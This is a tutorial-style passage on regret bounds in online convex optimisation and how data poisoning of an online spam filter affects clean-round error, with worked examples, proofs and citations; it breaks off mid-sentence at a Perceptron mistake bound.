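# Regret bounds in online convex optimisation and the analysis of poisoned data in sequential learning

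## What is an online learner, and what does regret measure?

An online learner is a program that picks a model, sees one example, suffers a loss, updates the model and repeats. More often, machine learning fits a model to a fixed collection of data in a training phase, then measures it on other data in a testing phase. Online learning interleaves the two phases, so every example tests the current model and then helps to train the next one. In *Online Learning Algorithms*, Cesa-Bianchi and Orabona mention online advertising, sensor networks and mobile applications as places where new data arrive fast enough to make this attractive.

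Anyone who supplies examples can influence the model, and some people may use this to damage it, which is called data poisoning. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes spammers who reported large amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam", and counts at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

The standard measure of an online learner's performance is regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a fixed model on the same examples. Some proven limits on regret hold even when an adversary chooses the examples, so regret is a reasonable starting point for analysing poisoning.

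### The protocol

Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, describes a simple linear spam filter that updates after every message. Each email is represented by a vector $x$ with one entry per dictionary word, which is 1 if the word appears in the email and 0 if it does not. The filter is a vector $w$ of weights, one per word, and its score for the email is the inner product $\langle w, x\rangle$, the sum of the weights of the words that appear. The filter classifies the email as valid if the score is positive and as spam if it is negative. The true label $y$ is $+1$ for a valid email and $-1$ for spam.

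Each round $t = 1, \dots, T$ then runs as follows.

1. The learner picks weights $w_t$ from a set $\mathcal{W}$ of allowed weights.
2. A message and its label arrive. Together they fix a loss function $f_t$, which assigns a loss to every filter the learner could have picked.
3. The learner suffers the loss $f_t(w_t)$.
4. The learner uses $f_t$ to update $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$.

The learner commits to $w_t$ before it sees $f_t$, and the protocol does not restrict where the messages come from. They could be drawn independently from a fixed distribution, or written by a spammer who has studied every earlier version of the filter. If $\mathcal{W}$ is a convex set (it contains the line segment between any two of its points) and every $f_t$ is a convex function, the setting is online convex optimisation.

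For simplicity, the protocol assumes that the label always arrives, but a real spam filter gets user feedback only on emails that reach the inbox, as Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi notes in his foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019).

### Convex losses and their gradients

Suppose the dictionary has two words, "meeting" and "prize", and the current filter is $w = (0.5, -1)$. A valid email containing both words has $x = (1, 1)$ and $y = +1$. Its score is $-0.5$, so the filter wrongly marks it as spam.

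The hinge loss is $\max(0,\, 1 - y\langle w, x\rangle)$, which here equals $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$. It falls to zero only when the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1, so a correct answer with a smaller score still has a positive loss. The logistic loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-y\langle w, x\rangle})$, which here equals $\ln(1 + e^{0.5}) \approx 0.97$. It shrinks as $y\langle w, x\rangle$ grows but never reaches zero.

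Both losses are convex in $w$. A function $f$ is convex if, for any two points $w$ and $v$ and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$f(\lambda w + (1-\lambda)v) \le \lambda f(w) + (1-\lambda) f(v).$$

In words, the loss of a blend of two filters is never more than the same blend of their losses. Take $v = (2, 0)$, which scores the email at 2 and has hinge loss 0. The filter halfway between $w$ and $v$ scores it at 0.75 and has hinge loss 0.25, which is less than the average of the two filters' losses, 1.5 and 0. A count of mistakes does not have this property. If one filter scores the email at $-1$ and another at $0.5$, only the first makes a mistake, so the average is half a mistake. But the filter halfway between them scores it at $-0.25$, which is a full mistake. The hinge loss is a usable substitute for the count because it is at least 1 on every mistake, so a limit on total hinge loss also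 limits the number of mistakes.

The gradient of a loss is the vector of its slopes, one per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For the hinge loss the gradient is $-yx$ while the loss is positive, and zero once the score clears the margin. (At the corner between the two cases there is no single slope, and a substitute called a subgradient does the same job.) In the example the gradient is $(-1, -1)$. Online gradient descent (OGD) steps against it:

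$$w_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{W}}(w_t - \eta\, g_t),$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of $f_t$ at $w_t$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{\mathcal{W}}$ moves the result to the nearest allowed point if the step has left $\mathcal{W}$. With $\eta = 0.5$ and no limit in the way, the filter becomes $(1, -0.5)$. The email's score rises from $-0.5$ to $0.5$, and its hinge loss drops from 1.5 to 0.5.

Nearly every result about such learners involves the diameter $D$ of $\mathcal{W}$, which is the largest distance between two allowed models, and the largest gradient norm $G$. The losses must be bounded in some way. Hazan points out that an adversary could otherwise make the first loss huge and keep shrinking the later ones, so that the learner never recovers from round one.

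### Regret, computed by hand

For a fixed model $u$, the comparator, the learner's regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\text{Regret}_T(u) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(w_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(u).$$

A simplified version of the filter has a single weight, on the word "prize", which can range over $[-1, 1]$. Five messages arrive, each containing that word. The third is labelled "valid" and the other four are labelled "spam". The learner runs OGD on the hinge loss, starting at $w_1 = 0$ with step size 0.5.

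| Round | Label | Weight $w_t$ | Learner's loss | Loss of $u = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spam | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | spam | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | valid | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | spam | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | spam | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 4 | 2 |

Any fixed weight $u$ has a total loss of $4(1 + u) + (1 - u) = 5 + 3u$ on this stream, so $u = -1$ is the best choice in hindsight, with a loss of 2. The learner's total loss is 4, so its regret against $u = -1$ is $4 - 2 = 2$. Regret against a worse comparator can be negative. For example, $u = 0$ has a total loss of 5, so the learner's regret against it is $4 - 5 = -1$. The learner does not need the best comparator as an input, because only the analysis uses it.

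If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the learner's average loss over a long stream approaches that of the best fixed model or falls below it. For example, a regret of 20 after 100 messages would mean an average excess loss of 0.2 per message, and a regret of 200 after 10,000 messages would mean 0.02. OGD can guarantee such slow growth in regret for convex losses with bounded $D$ and $G$.

Orabona traces the idea of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 proposed comparing each action with the best action for the true state of the world. John Milnor seems to have suggested the word "regret", which Savage disliked because he found it "charged with emotion". James Hannan extended the idea to repeated games in 1957.

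### Why compare with another model at all?

The number of messages the filter gets wrong is not a useful measure against an adversary, though it is a more natural one than regret. *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2011) gives the simplest attack, in which the adversary asks the same question every round, waits for the learner's answer, and declares the opposite answer correct. Every prediction is then wrong, and the hinge loss is at least 1 in every round whatever the algorithm does.

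Sometimes no fixed filter could have done better than the learner. Suppose the same message arrives twice, once labelled valid and once labelled spam. A filter that gives it the score $s$ loses $\max(0, 1 - s) + \max(0, 1 + s)$ over the pair, which is never less than 2. On a stream of such pairs, every fixed filter's loss averages at least 1 per message. Regret subtracts this unavoidable loss. If the labels had instead all been "valid" because the learner kept answering "spam", a fixed filter could have had zero loss, and the learner's regret would be large.

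Measuring the learner against the best fixed answer does not by itself make low regret possible. Suppose the learner must answer yes or no and incurs a loss of 1 for each mistake. The contrarian adversary forces $T$ mistakes, while one of the two constant answers, "always spam" or "always valid", is wrong at most $T/2$ times. Regret is then at least $T/2$, a result that Shalev-Shwartz credits to Thomas Cover. Convex losses let the learner avoid this by hedging, since a score near zero incurs a loss of about 1 whichever label arrives.

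Low regret also does not guarantee a good filter. If every fixed filter does badly on the stream, a learner can match the best of them and still be useless. This matters a good deal when some of the examples are fake.

### Poisoned rounds

If message 3 in the table was really spam that a spammer had reported as valid, then round 3 is poisoned and the other four rounds are clean. The number of poisoned rounds, $k$, is 1 out of $T = 5$. On the clean rounds the learner lost $1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 2$. Without message 3, the learner's weights on those four messages would have been $0, -0.5, -1, -1$ and its losses would have summed to 1.5. The fake report therefore raised the loss on the clean rounds by 0.5.

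The loss of 2 on message 3 is no cause for concern, since the filter was right and the label was false. Van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, therefore sum regret over the clean rounds only. They call this robust regret; a plainer name is clean regret. In the example, clean regret against $u = -1$ is $2 - 0 = 2$. Keeping clean regret low is difficult because the learner doesn't know which rounds are clean.

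An attacker can poison training data with correctly labelled examples. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a widely used filter, with spam emails full of ordinary dictionary words. Once the victim had trained the filter on these emails, correctly labelled as spam, it treated ordinary words as evidence of spam and filtered out legitimate mail. An organisation would retrain SpamBayes periodically, perhaps weekly, so it was not quite an online learner. With a training set of 10,000 emails, about 100 attack emails (1%) made the filter useless. That percentage understates how much text the attacker added, because the emails were very long. When attack emails made up 2% of messages, those in one version of the attack contained about seven times as many words as the whole original dataset. The number of poisoned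 examples is therefore a poor measure of an attacker's power unless something also limits their size.

Papers differ on what the attacker may do with the budget $k$, so their bounds can look alike without being comparable. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, let the attacker insert examples but not alter existing ones. They reason that systems routinely collect new reviews and user feedback, while changing stored data would require a break-in. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, let the attacker alter up to a fixed number of examples. This threat is somewhat different because each alteration also removes a genuine example. Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, consider corruption of the gradients that the learner receives, and their $k$ measures the total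 amount of corruption rather than the number of corrupted rounds.

### What the attacker wants

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, define two attackers. The semi-online attacker knows the entire clean stream in advance, may insert examples at any position, and cares only about the final model. The aim might be to steer that model to a chosen target, or to give it a high error on new data. The fully online attacker sees only the past, can insert examples only at positions fixed beforehand, and tries to maximise the learner's total loss on the clean examples,

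$$\sum_{t \notin I} f_t(w_t),$$

where $I$ is the set of poisoned rounds. The earlier paper by Wang and Chaudhuri used the same two names but gave both attackers knowledge of the whole stream. The 2019 definitions are the ones to keep in mind.

The five-message stream shows why the attacker's goal matters. If the fake report comes last instead of third, the learner's loss on the four clean messages is 1.5, the same as with no attack, so the fully online attacker has achieved nothing. But the last update moves the weight from $-1$ back to $-0.5$, so the semi-online attacker has damaged the filter that goes into service. Clean regret relates directly to the fully online attacker's objective, but because it is a sum over the stream, a small value does not rule out a bad final model.

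### A defence as a set of admissible examples

Both of these attackers face a learner that may screen its input. Wang and colleagues model the screening as a feasible set $\mathcal{F}$. The learner updates on examples in $\mathcal{F}$ and discards the rest. The attacker knows $\mathcal{F}$ and the learning algorithm. This assumption favours the attacker, but a defence that depends on keeping them secret fails once someone works them out.

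The simplest feasible set contains every example whose vector $x$ has length at most some radius $R$. In the word-vector representation, an email with $m$ distinct words has length $\sqrt{m}$, so $R = 20$ admits emails with up to 400 distinct words. An email containing the whole 98,568-word dictionary that Nelson and colleagues used would have length 314, so a filter using this set would reject it. The filter would also reject a genuine newsletter with 500 distinct words and admit a short spam message with a false label. Because the hinge-loss gradient is $-yx$, the filter does limit $G$, and no admitted example can move the weights by more than $\eta R$.

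Wang and Chaudhuri's learner moves an outlying example to the nearest point of $\mathcal{F}$ instead of discarding it. Steinhardt and colleagues distinguish fixed defences, where the poisoned data do not affect $\mathcal{F}$, from data-dependent ones, where the defender computes $\mathcal{F}$ from data that may include the poison. A data-dependent defence is easier to build in practice, but the attacker can try to shift $\mathcal{F}$.

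Steinhardt and colleagues also use regret for a different purpose, to bound the error in their estimate of the worst loss an attacker could cause. Their defended model trains offline on a complete dataset, and the online learner is only part of a simulated game between attacker and defender that produces the estimate. For a spam filter that updates after every message, regret is instead computed from the deployed filter's own losses, and the question is how much $k$ poisoned rounds can raise its error on the other $T - k$.

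## Why does a regret bound hold even when an adversary picks every example?

When the losses are convex, OGD has a regret bound against any adversary because it lets each example move the model only a little. Follow-the-leader has no such limit. In every round it plays the model with the lowest total loss so far, which works on some streams, but an adversary can make it lose in almost every round.

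### A learner that fails

In an example from *Online Learning*, the model is a single weight in $[-1, 1]$ and every loss is linear, $f_t(w) = z_t w$. With the example's signs reversed, the slopes $z_t$ are $0.5, -1, 1, -1, 1$ and so on. The weight with the lowest total loss so far is always $-1$ or $1$, whichever has the opposite sign to the sum of the slopes so far.

| Round | Slope $z_t$ | Sum of earlier slopes | Leader's weight | Loss |
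|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 (any choice ties) | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

The pattern continues throughout the stream. After $T$ rounds, follow-the-leader has a total loss of $T - 1$, while a fixed weight of 0 has none, so follow-the-leader's regret grows linearly with $T$.

A spammer could do nearly the same thing to the one-word filter. For a weight in $[-1, 1]$, the hinge loss on a message containing "prize" is exactly $1 - yw$, which has slope 1 for spam and $-1$ for a valid message. Messages with alternating labels therefore produce the stream above, apart from the first slope of 0.5, which only breaks ties. The filter swings between treating "prize" as the strongest possible evidence of spam and of a valid message, and each time the next label is the opposite of what the filter predicts.

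### The proof for online gradient descent

*Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) introduced projected online gradient descent for arbitrary sequences of convex losses. Its motivating examples were factories and farms, where people must decide what to produce before they know what it will be worth.

The proof follows one quantity, the squared distance $\|w_t - u\|^2$ between the learner's model and the comparator. It has four steps.

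1. A convex function lies above each of its tangents. Comparing the loss at $u$ with the tangent at $w_t$ gives
$$f_t(w_t) - f_t(u) \le \langle g_t, w_t - u\rangle.$$

2. Before any projection, OGD moves to $w_t - \eta g_t$. Expanding the square gives
$$\|w_t - \eta g_t - u\|^2 = \|w_t - u\|^2 - 2\eta\langle g_t, w_t - u\rangle + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

3. Projecting onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point inside the set, and $u$ is inside $\mathcal{W}$. So $\|w_{t+1} - u\|^2$ is at most the right-hand side of step 2. Rearranging, and using step 1, gives
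$$f_t(w_t) - f_t(u) \le \frac{\|w_t - u\|^2 - \|w_{t+1} - u\|^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\|g_t\|^2.$$

4. In the sum over all rounds, each intermediate distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. The first is at most $D^2$, and dropping the last can only make the bound larger. With $\|g_t\| \le G$,
$$\text{Regret}_T(u) \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2}.$$

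A small step size makes the first term large, because the learner takes a long time to get anywhere. A large step size makes the second term large, because the learner overshoots. The two terms are equal at $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$, which minimises their sum and gives

$$\text{Regret}_T(u) \le DG\sqrt{T}.$$

For $D = 2$, $G = 1$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the step size is 0.02 and the two terms of the bound are 100 each, so regret is at most 200 in total, or 0.02 per round. On the stream where follow-the-leader failed, OGD starting from 0 with this step size alternates between weights of $-0.01$ and $0.01$. It loses 0.01 per round after the first, or about 100 in total, compared with 9,999 for follow-the-leader.

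By step 3, if the learner does much worse than $u$ in some round, its update must bring it closer to $u$. Its distance from $u$ can't fall below zero, so large losses can't keep accumulating. The term $\eta\|g_t\|^2/2$ accounts for the extra loss the learner can incur by committing to $w_t$ before seeing $f_t$.

The five-message stream from the previous section, with $\eta = 0.5$ and $u = -1$, shows both effects. The squared distance to $u$ falls from 1 to 0, which contributes $1/(2 \times 0.5) = 1$ to the regret. Four messages have a gradient of size 1 and the last has a gradient of 0, so the gradient terms add $4 \times 0.25 = 1$. The sum is 2, which equals the regret found by hand.

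The step size above depends on $T$, so a learner that doesn't know $T$ in advance can use $\eta_t = D/(G\sqrt{t})$ instead. This raises the bound by a factor of at most 1.5, to 300 in the example. The learner can also avoid needing $G$ by replacing $G\sqrt{t}$ with the square root of the sum of squared gradient norms so far. *Online Learning* shows that, with a suitable constant, the regret is then at most $D\sqrt{2\sum_t \|g_t\|^2}$. This bound is 283 in the example if every gradient has size 1, and less if some are smaller.

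### What the adversary can and cannot do

None of the four steps uses a probability or any fact about how $f_t$ was chosen. Each is an inequality between the losses and gradients that occurred, so the bound holds on every stream, even if a spammer reads the current weights before writing each message. The adversary also moves second in every round of the game that Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2018) study in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*. They give spam detection and network security as areas where such a worst-case analysis is realistic.

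The proof uses the convexity of the losses, the diameter $D$ and the gradient limit $G$. Together, $D$ and $G$ restrict how far a single example can move the model. One update moves it by at most $\eta G$, which is 0.02 in the worked example. Crossing the whole set therefore takes at least $D/(\eta G) = \sqrt{T} = 100$ updates, all in the same direction, whereas one message was enough under follow-the-leader.

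Mislabelled messages can raise the comparator's loss as well as the learner's, so the regret bound does not by itself limit the learner's errors on clean messages.

### No learner can do much better

Coin flips show that $\sqrt{T}$ is the right order. Suppose every message contains "prize" and a fair coin decides its label. The slope of the loss is then 1 or $-1$ with equal probability. The learner picks its weight before the flip, so its expected loss is 1 per message whichever weight it picks. The comparator is chosen after all the flips. Over 10,000 flips, the number of spam labels and the number of valid labels differ by about 80 on average, and a fixed weight at the end of $[-1, 1]$ that favours the more common label has a total loss lower by that difference. Every learner therefore has an expected regret of about 80 on this stream.

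If the average regret over all sequences of flips is 80, at least one sequence gives a regret of 80 or more. An adversary who knows a deterministic learner's algorithm can find such a sequence and play it. For general sets, *Online Learning* gives a lower bound of $\frac{\sqrt{2}}{4}DG\sqrt{T}$, which is about 71 here. OGD's guarantee of 200 is within a factor of three of that, so a better algorithm could improve the worst case only by a constant factor.

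No adversary chooses the coin-flip labels. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* points out that regret of order $DG\sqrt{T}$ is unavoidable even when the losses come from a fixed distribution. An adversary who controls every message can push OGD's regret to at most 200, two and a half times the regret any learner incurs from pure noise.

Random noise is nearly as bad for a learner as a deliberate opponent. Abernethy and colleagues explain this with von Neumann's minimax theorem, which gives conditions under which the order of play in a game doesn't affect its outcome. They show that the lowest regret a learner can guarantee equals the highest expected regret in a second game. In that game, the adversary first announces a probability distribution for the next example, which may depend on the past, and the learner responds with the best model for that distribution. Any random process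 the adversary could announce, including independent coin flips, therefore gives a lower bound on regret in the original game.

The same argument shows what happens when the gradient limit fails. In *Scale-Free Online Learning* (2016), Orabona and Pál let the sizes of the gradients differ from round to round. For any list of sizes $a_1, \dots, a_T$, coin-flip signs force an expected regret of at least

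$$\frac{D}{\sqrt{8}}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t^2}.$$

With $D = 2$ and 10,000 gradients of size 1, this is 71. If one of those gradients has size 1,000 instead, it is 711. So one outsized example can force more regret than all the others together, whatever the algorithm, which is why it matters to limit the size of admissible examples.

### Curved losses and logarithmic regret

The coin-flip stream is hard because its losses are straight lines, whose slope is the same everywhere in the set. Some losses curve upwards by at least a fixed amount. A loss is $\mu$-strongly convex if, for all allowed $w$ and $u$,

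$$f(u) \ge f(w) + \langle g, u - w\rangle + \frac{\mu}{2}\|u - w\|^2,$$

where $g$ is the gradient at $w$. The squared error $(w - y)^2$ has this property with $\mu = 2$. The hinge loss does not, but adding a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$ on large weights gives it the property, a common practice when training linear classifiers. The regret then includes the penalty for both the learner and the comparator.

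With strong convexity, step 1 of the proof gains an extra term, $-\frac{\mu}{2}\|w_t - u\|^2$. If the learner uses shrinking steps $\eta_t = 1/(\mu t)$, the total coefficient of $\|w_t - u\|^2$ in the summed bound is

$$\frac{\mu t}{2} - \frac{\mu (t-1)}{2} - \frac{\mu}{2} = 0.$$

All the distance terms cancel except the last, which is negative. Only the gradient terms remain, and since $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1T \le 1 + \ln T$,

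$$\text{Regret}_T(u) \le \frac{G^2}{2\mu}(1 + \ln T).$$

Elad Hazan and co-workers first proved this in 2006. The improvement depends on $\mu$ as well as on $T$. For the one-word filter with $\mu = 0.1$, the largest gradient is 1.1 and the bound after 10,000 messages is about 62, compared with 220 from the general bound. With $\mu = 0.01$ it is about 521, compared with 202 from the general bound, and the logarithmic bound becomes the smaller of the two only on a much longer stream.

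Follow-the-leader also works on some curved losses. Suppose the learner guesses a number in $[0, 1]$ each round and its loss is the squared error. The best past guess is the average of the numbers so far, and the $t$-th number can shift that average by at most $1/t$. *Online Learning* proves that the regret is at most $4 + 4\ln T$, whoever picks the numbers. OGD with steps $1/(2t)$, started at 0, makes the same guesses as follow-the-leader from round 2 on. The curvature keeps the best past guess from jumping across the set, so the learner needs no added regularisation.

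### When some rounds lack curvature

Steps of $1/(\mu t)$ are risky if some losses are not $\mu$-strongly convex. Kamijima and Ito (2024), in *Contaminated Online Convex Optimization*, study $k$-contaminated streams, in which all but $k$ of the losses belong to a favourable class, such as the $\mu$-strongly convex losses.

OGD with steps of order $1/t$ can have high regret on these streams. On purely linear losses, an adversary can alternate the sign of the slope for a fixed fraction of the rounds, then hold it at whichever sign penalises the learner's current weight. By then the steps are so small that the weight takes another fixed fraction of the stream to cross the set, and the regret grows in proportion to $T$. With $k$ linear rounds among curved ones, the worst-case regret is of order $\log T + k$ for fixed $D$, $G$ and $\mu$.

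Other algorithms reduce the $k$ to roughly its square root. Kamijima and Ito prove that every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order

$$\frac{G^2}{\mu}\log T + GD\sqrt{k}.$$

The two terms come from two hard streams, and the adversary picks one of them at random. Every loss is curved in the first stream, while the second has $k$ rounds of general convex losses. If the learner finds out after each round whether the loss was curved, it can match this order by adjusting its step size differently after curved losses than after general ones.

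A learner that sees only gradients can come close. Kamijima and Ito analyse Maler, an existing algorithm that runs many gradient-based learners with different step sizes and plays a weighted average of their models. Write $R$ for the sum of the terms $\langle g_t, w_t - u\rangle$, which is at least the regret, and $S$ for the sum of the squared distances $\|w_t - u\|^2$. Maler guarantees that $R$ is at most of order $G\sqrt{S\log T}$ on any convex losses. Curvature in all but $k$ rounds limits $S$ in turn, because whenever the regret is non-negative,

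$$S \le \frac{2}{\mu}R + kD^2.$$

Substituting this into Maler's guarantee gives an inequality with $R$ on one side and $\sqrt{R}$ on the other. Solving it yields regret of order $(G^2/\mu + GD)\log T + GD\sqrt{k\log T}$. The term that depends on $k$ exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$, and Kamijima and Ito suspect that the upper bound is the loose one.

A finer measure can also replace the count $k$, counting a round with half the reference curvature as half a round. *Gradient-Only Online Convex Optimization with a Single Quadratic Leader* (Asgari, 2026), a paper written entirely by GPT-6 Astra, uses this measure for an algorithm that does not need to know $T$, $G$ or the curvature. The algorithm maintains a single quadratic function instead of Maler's collection of learners. Even with no curvature, its regret is at most $\sqrt{2}D\sqrt{\sum_t\|g_t\|^2} + 2D\max_t\|g_t\|$,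 which is 287 in the running example.

"Contamination" in this sense describes the shape of a loss function, not poisoning, and accurate data can produce it. In Kamijima and Ito's example of online linear regression, each round brings a batch of data points, and the curvature of the loss depends on how varied their inputs are. If the inputs in a batch of accurate measurements all lie along one line, the loss has no curvature in the other directions, so the batch counts as contaminated. Conversely, if a spam filter uses the penalised hinge loss, the loss for a spam message falsely reported as valid has the same curvature as the loss for a genuine one. A stream with 1,000 such reports has $k = 0$ in Kamijima and Ito's sense, and the logarithmic bound applies to it unchanged.

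Their regret also covers every round, including the contaminated ones. Van Erven and colleagues note that an extra term of order $k$ is unavoidable for their clean regret.

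## What does regret on a poisoned stream say about error on the clean examples?

A learner can have low regret on a poisoned stream and high error on the clean part of it. Suppose the one-word filter receives 9,000 spam messages containing "prize", all correctly labelled, and an attacker adds 1,000 more with the false label "valid". The filter runs OGD from a weight of 0 with a step size of 0.02. Each correctly labelled message moves the weight 0.02 towards $-1$, and each mislabelled one moves it 0.02 towards 1.

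The attacker first sends 50 fakes, which raise the weight to 1, and then sends one fake after every genuine message. During this alternation, the weight is 1 when each genuine message arrives, so the filter incurs the largest possible loss, 2. The genuine message lowers the weight to 0.98, and the next fake raises it back to 1. Once the fakes run out, 100 genuine messages bring the weight down to $-1$, where it stays.

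| Stretch | Clean messages | Fakes | Learner's loss, clean | Learner's loss, fakes | Loss of $u=-1$, fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb to 1 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 25.5 | 100 |
| Alternation | 950 | 950 | 1,900 | 19 | 1,900 |
| Return to −1 | 100 | 0 | 101 | 0 | 0 |
| Remainder | 7,950 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 2,001 | 44.5 | 2,000 |

The best fixed weight for the whole stream is $u=-1$, which has a loss of 0 on the clean messages and 2,000 on the fakes. The learner's total loss is 2,045.5, so its regret is 45.5, well within the guaranteed bound of 200. But its clean regret is 2,001, when it would have been 25.5 without the fakes.

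### Separating the clean rounds from the poisoned ones

Let $I$ be the set of $k$ poisoned rounds. Taking their part out of the total regret leaves

$$\sum_{t\notin I}\bigl(f_t(w_t)-f_t(u)\bigr)=\text{Regret}_T(u)+\sum_{t\in I}\bigl(f_t(u)-f_t(w_t)\bigr).$$

In the example, this is $2{,}001 = 45.5 + 1{,}955.5$. The last sum is large whenever the learner fits the poisoned examples much better than the comparator does, which is what an attacker tries to cause.

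The gradient limit restricts how large it can get. If the poisoned losses also have gradients of norm at most $G$, a loss changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance, and $w_t$ and $u$ are at most $D$ apart. Each term is therefore at most $DG$. Adding OGD's regret bound gives

$$\text{Clean regret}\le DG\sqrt{T}+kDG.$$

Van Erven and colleagues use the same split in their proofs, but apply it to the terms $\langle g_t, w_t-u\rangle$ instead of the losses. Their version requires the gradient limit to hold only at the models the learner played.

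For $D=2$, $G=1$ and $T=10{,}000$, the first term is 200. With $k=100$ the second term is also 200, so clean regret is at most 400, or an average of about 0.04 over the 9,900 clean rounds. With $k=1{,}000$ the bound is 2,200, or about 0.24 per clean round. The two terms are equal at $k=\sqrt{T}$, so an attacker who poisons fewer than $\sqrt{T}$ examples can't double the bound.

With $k=1{,}000$ fakes, the attack above produces a clean regret of 2,001 against a bound of 2,200, so the bound for plain OGD could not be much lower at that $k$. With 100 fakes, the same attack produces a clean regret of 201 against a bound of 400.

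OGD gets this guarantee without any defence and without knowing $k$. The guarantee holds for any allowed model $u$, including the one that is best on the clean rounds. But it requires the limit on poisoned gradients, so it doesn't apply if an attacker can make them arbitrarily large.

A fixed comparator is a poor standard if the clean data change over time. Barik, Krishna and Tan (2024), in *LEARN*, compare the learner in each clean round with the best model for that round. For strongly convex losses on a bounded set, their algorithm has clean regret of order $\sqrt{V_T T}+k$, where $V_T$ is the total distance the best model moves between rounds. Changes in the data increase the first term, but the poisoning term is still linear in $k$.

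### When the attacker alters examples

So far the attacker has added messages. If they instead change the label on a genuine message, the learner arguably still owes a good answer on the original. Zhang and Cutkosky measure regret this way, over all $T$ rounds and with the true losses. Let $g_t$ be the true gradient and $e_t$ the change the attacker makes to it, so that the learner receives $g_t+e_t$. The regret on the true losses is then at most

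$$\sum_t\langle g_t+e_t,\,w_t-u\rangle+D\sum_t\|e_t\|.$$

OGD controls the first sum. The second term equals $kDG$ if $k$ now stands for $\frac1G\sum_t\|e_t\|$, the total corruption in units of $G$.

This $k$ can be larger or smaller than the number of poisoned rounds. Flipping a label in the one-word filter reverses the gradient, which changes it by 2, so 1,000 flips give $k=2{,}000$ and a bound of 4,200. If the 1,000 fakes in the table had been genuine spam with flipped labels, the learner's regret on the true losses would have been 3,956.5. An attacker who shifts all 10,000 gradients by 0.01 each has $k=100$ and adds only 200 to the bound. Counting poisoned rounds instead would give $k=10{,}000$ for this attack, and a bound larger than the worst possible regret.

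### From hinge loss to mistakes

Because the hinge loss is at least 1 on every mistake, the clean regret bound also limits the number of clean messages that the filter gets wrong:

$$\text{clean mistakes}\le\sum_{t\notin I}f_t(u)+DG\sqrt{T}+kDG.$$

If some allowed filter has no hinge loss on the clean messages, the learner misclassifies at most 400 of the 9,900 clean messages (4%) when $k=100$, and at most 2,200 of the 9,000 (24%) when $k=1{,}000$. In the attack above, it misclassified about 1,000. Most of those mistakes had a hinge loss of 2, so counting the loss instead of the mistakes overstated the damage by a factor of two.

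The comparison is also uneven, because it measures the learner by its mistakes and the comparator by its hinge loss. *Online Learning* describes this kind of guarantee, a mistake bound, as weaker than a regret bound. A comparator whose scores all have size 0.5 can classify all 9,000 clean messages correctly and still have a hinge loss of 4,500. Doubling its weights would remove that loss, but the allowed set may have to be twice as wide to contain the new weights, which would double $D$.

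The figures of 4% and 24% also depend on $DG$ being small. If the filter accepts emails with up to 400 distinct words, $G$ is 20 in the word-vector representation. With $D=2$, the bound for $k=100$ becomes $4{,}000+4{,}000=8{,}000$ mistakes on 9,900 clean messages. At $k=147$, under 1.5% of the stream, the bound exceeds the number of clean messages and is therefore uninformative. Dividing every word vector by 20 would reduce $G$ to 1, but the weights would have to be 20 times larger to produce the same scores.

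### A cruder bound for non-negative losses

There is a shorter route when losses can't be negative, as with the hinge loss. The learner's clean loss is then at most its total loss, so the ordinary regret bound gives

$$\sum_{t\notin I}f_t(w_t)\le\sum_{t\notin I}f_t(u)+\sum_{t\in I}f_t(u)+DG\sqrt{T}.$$

The bound now includes the comparator's total loss on the poisoned examples instead of the earlier bound's $kDG$. In the one-word filter the two terms are equal, because $u=-1$ loses 2 on each fake and $DG$ is also 2.

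The two bounds can differ much more in other problems. Suppose the learner estimates a temperature between $-1$ and 1 degrees, its loss is the absolute error, and a hundred fake sensor readings are all 1,000 degrees. Every allowed estimate has a loss of about 1,000 on each fake reading, so the cruder bound rises by about 100,000. But the losses of any two allowed estimates differ by at most 2 on each fake reading, so the earlier bound rises by only 200.

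The cruder bound is sometimes better. If the allowed weights fill a ball of radius 10 and messages have length at most 1, then $DG=20$, while a comparator of length 1 has a hinge loss of at most 2 on any message. If the comparator classifies the poisoned examples correctly with a score of size 1 or more, they add nothing to this bound. So correctly labelled poison can do serious damage only if filters that suit the clean mail do badly on it. The dictionary emails of Nelson and colleagues plausibly fit this description, because a linear filter that treats ordinary words as signs of valid mail would give a high score to an email full of them, although its correct label is spam.

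For the Perceptron, a classifier that updates only after a mistake, *Online Learning* proves a bound of this type that does not grow with $T$. If no message is longer than $R$ and the comparator's total hinge loss is $L$, the number of mistakes $M$ satisfies

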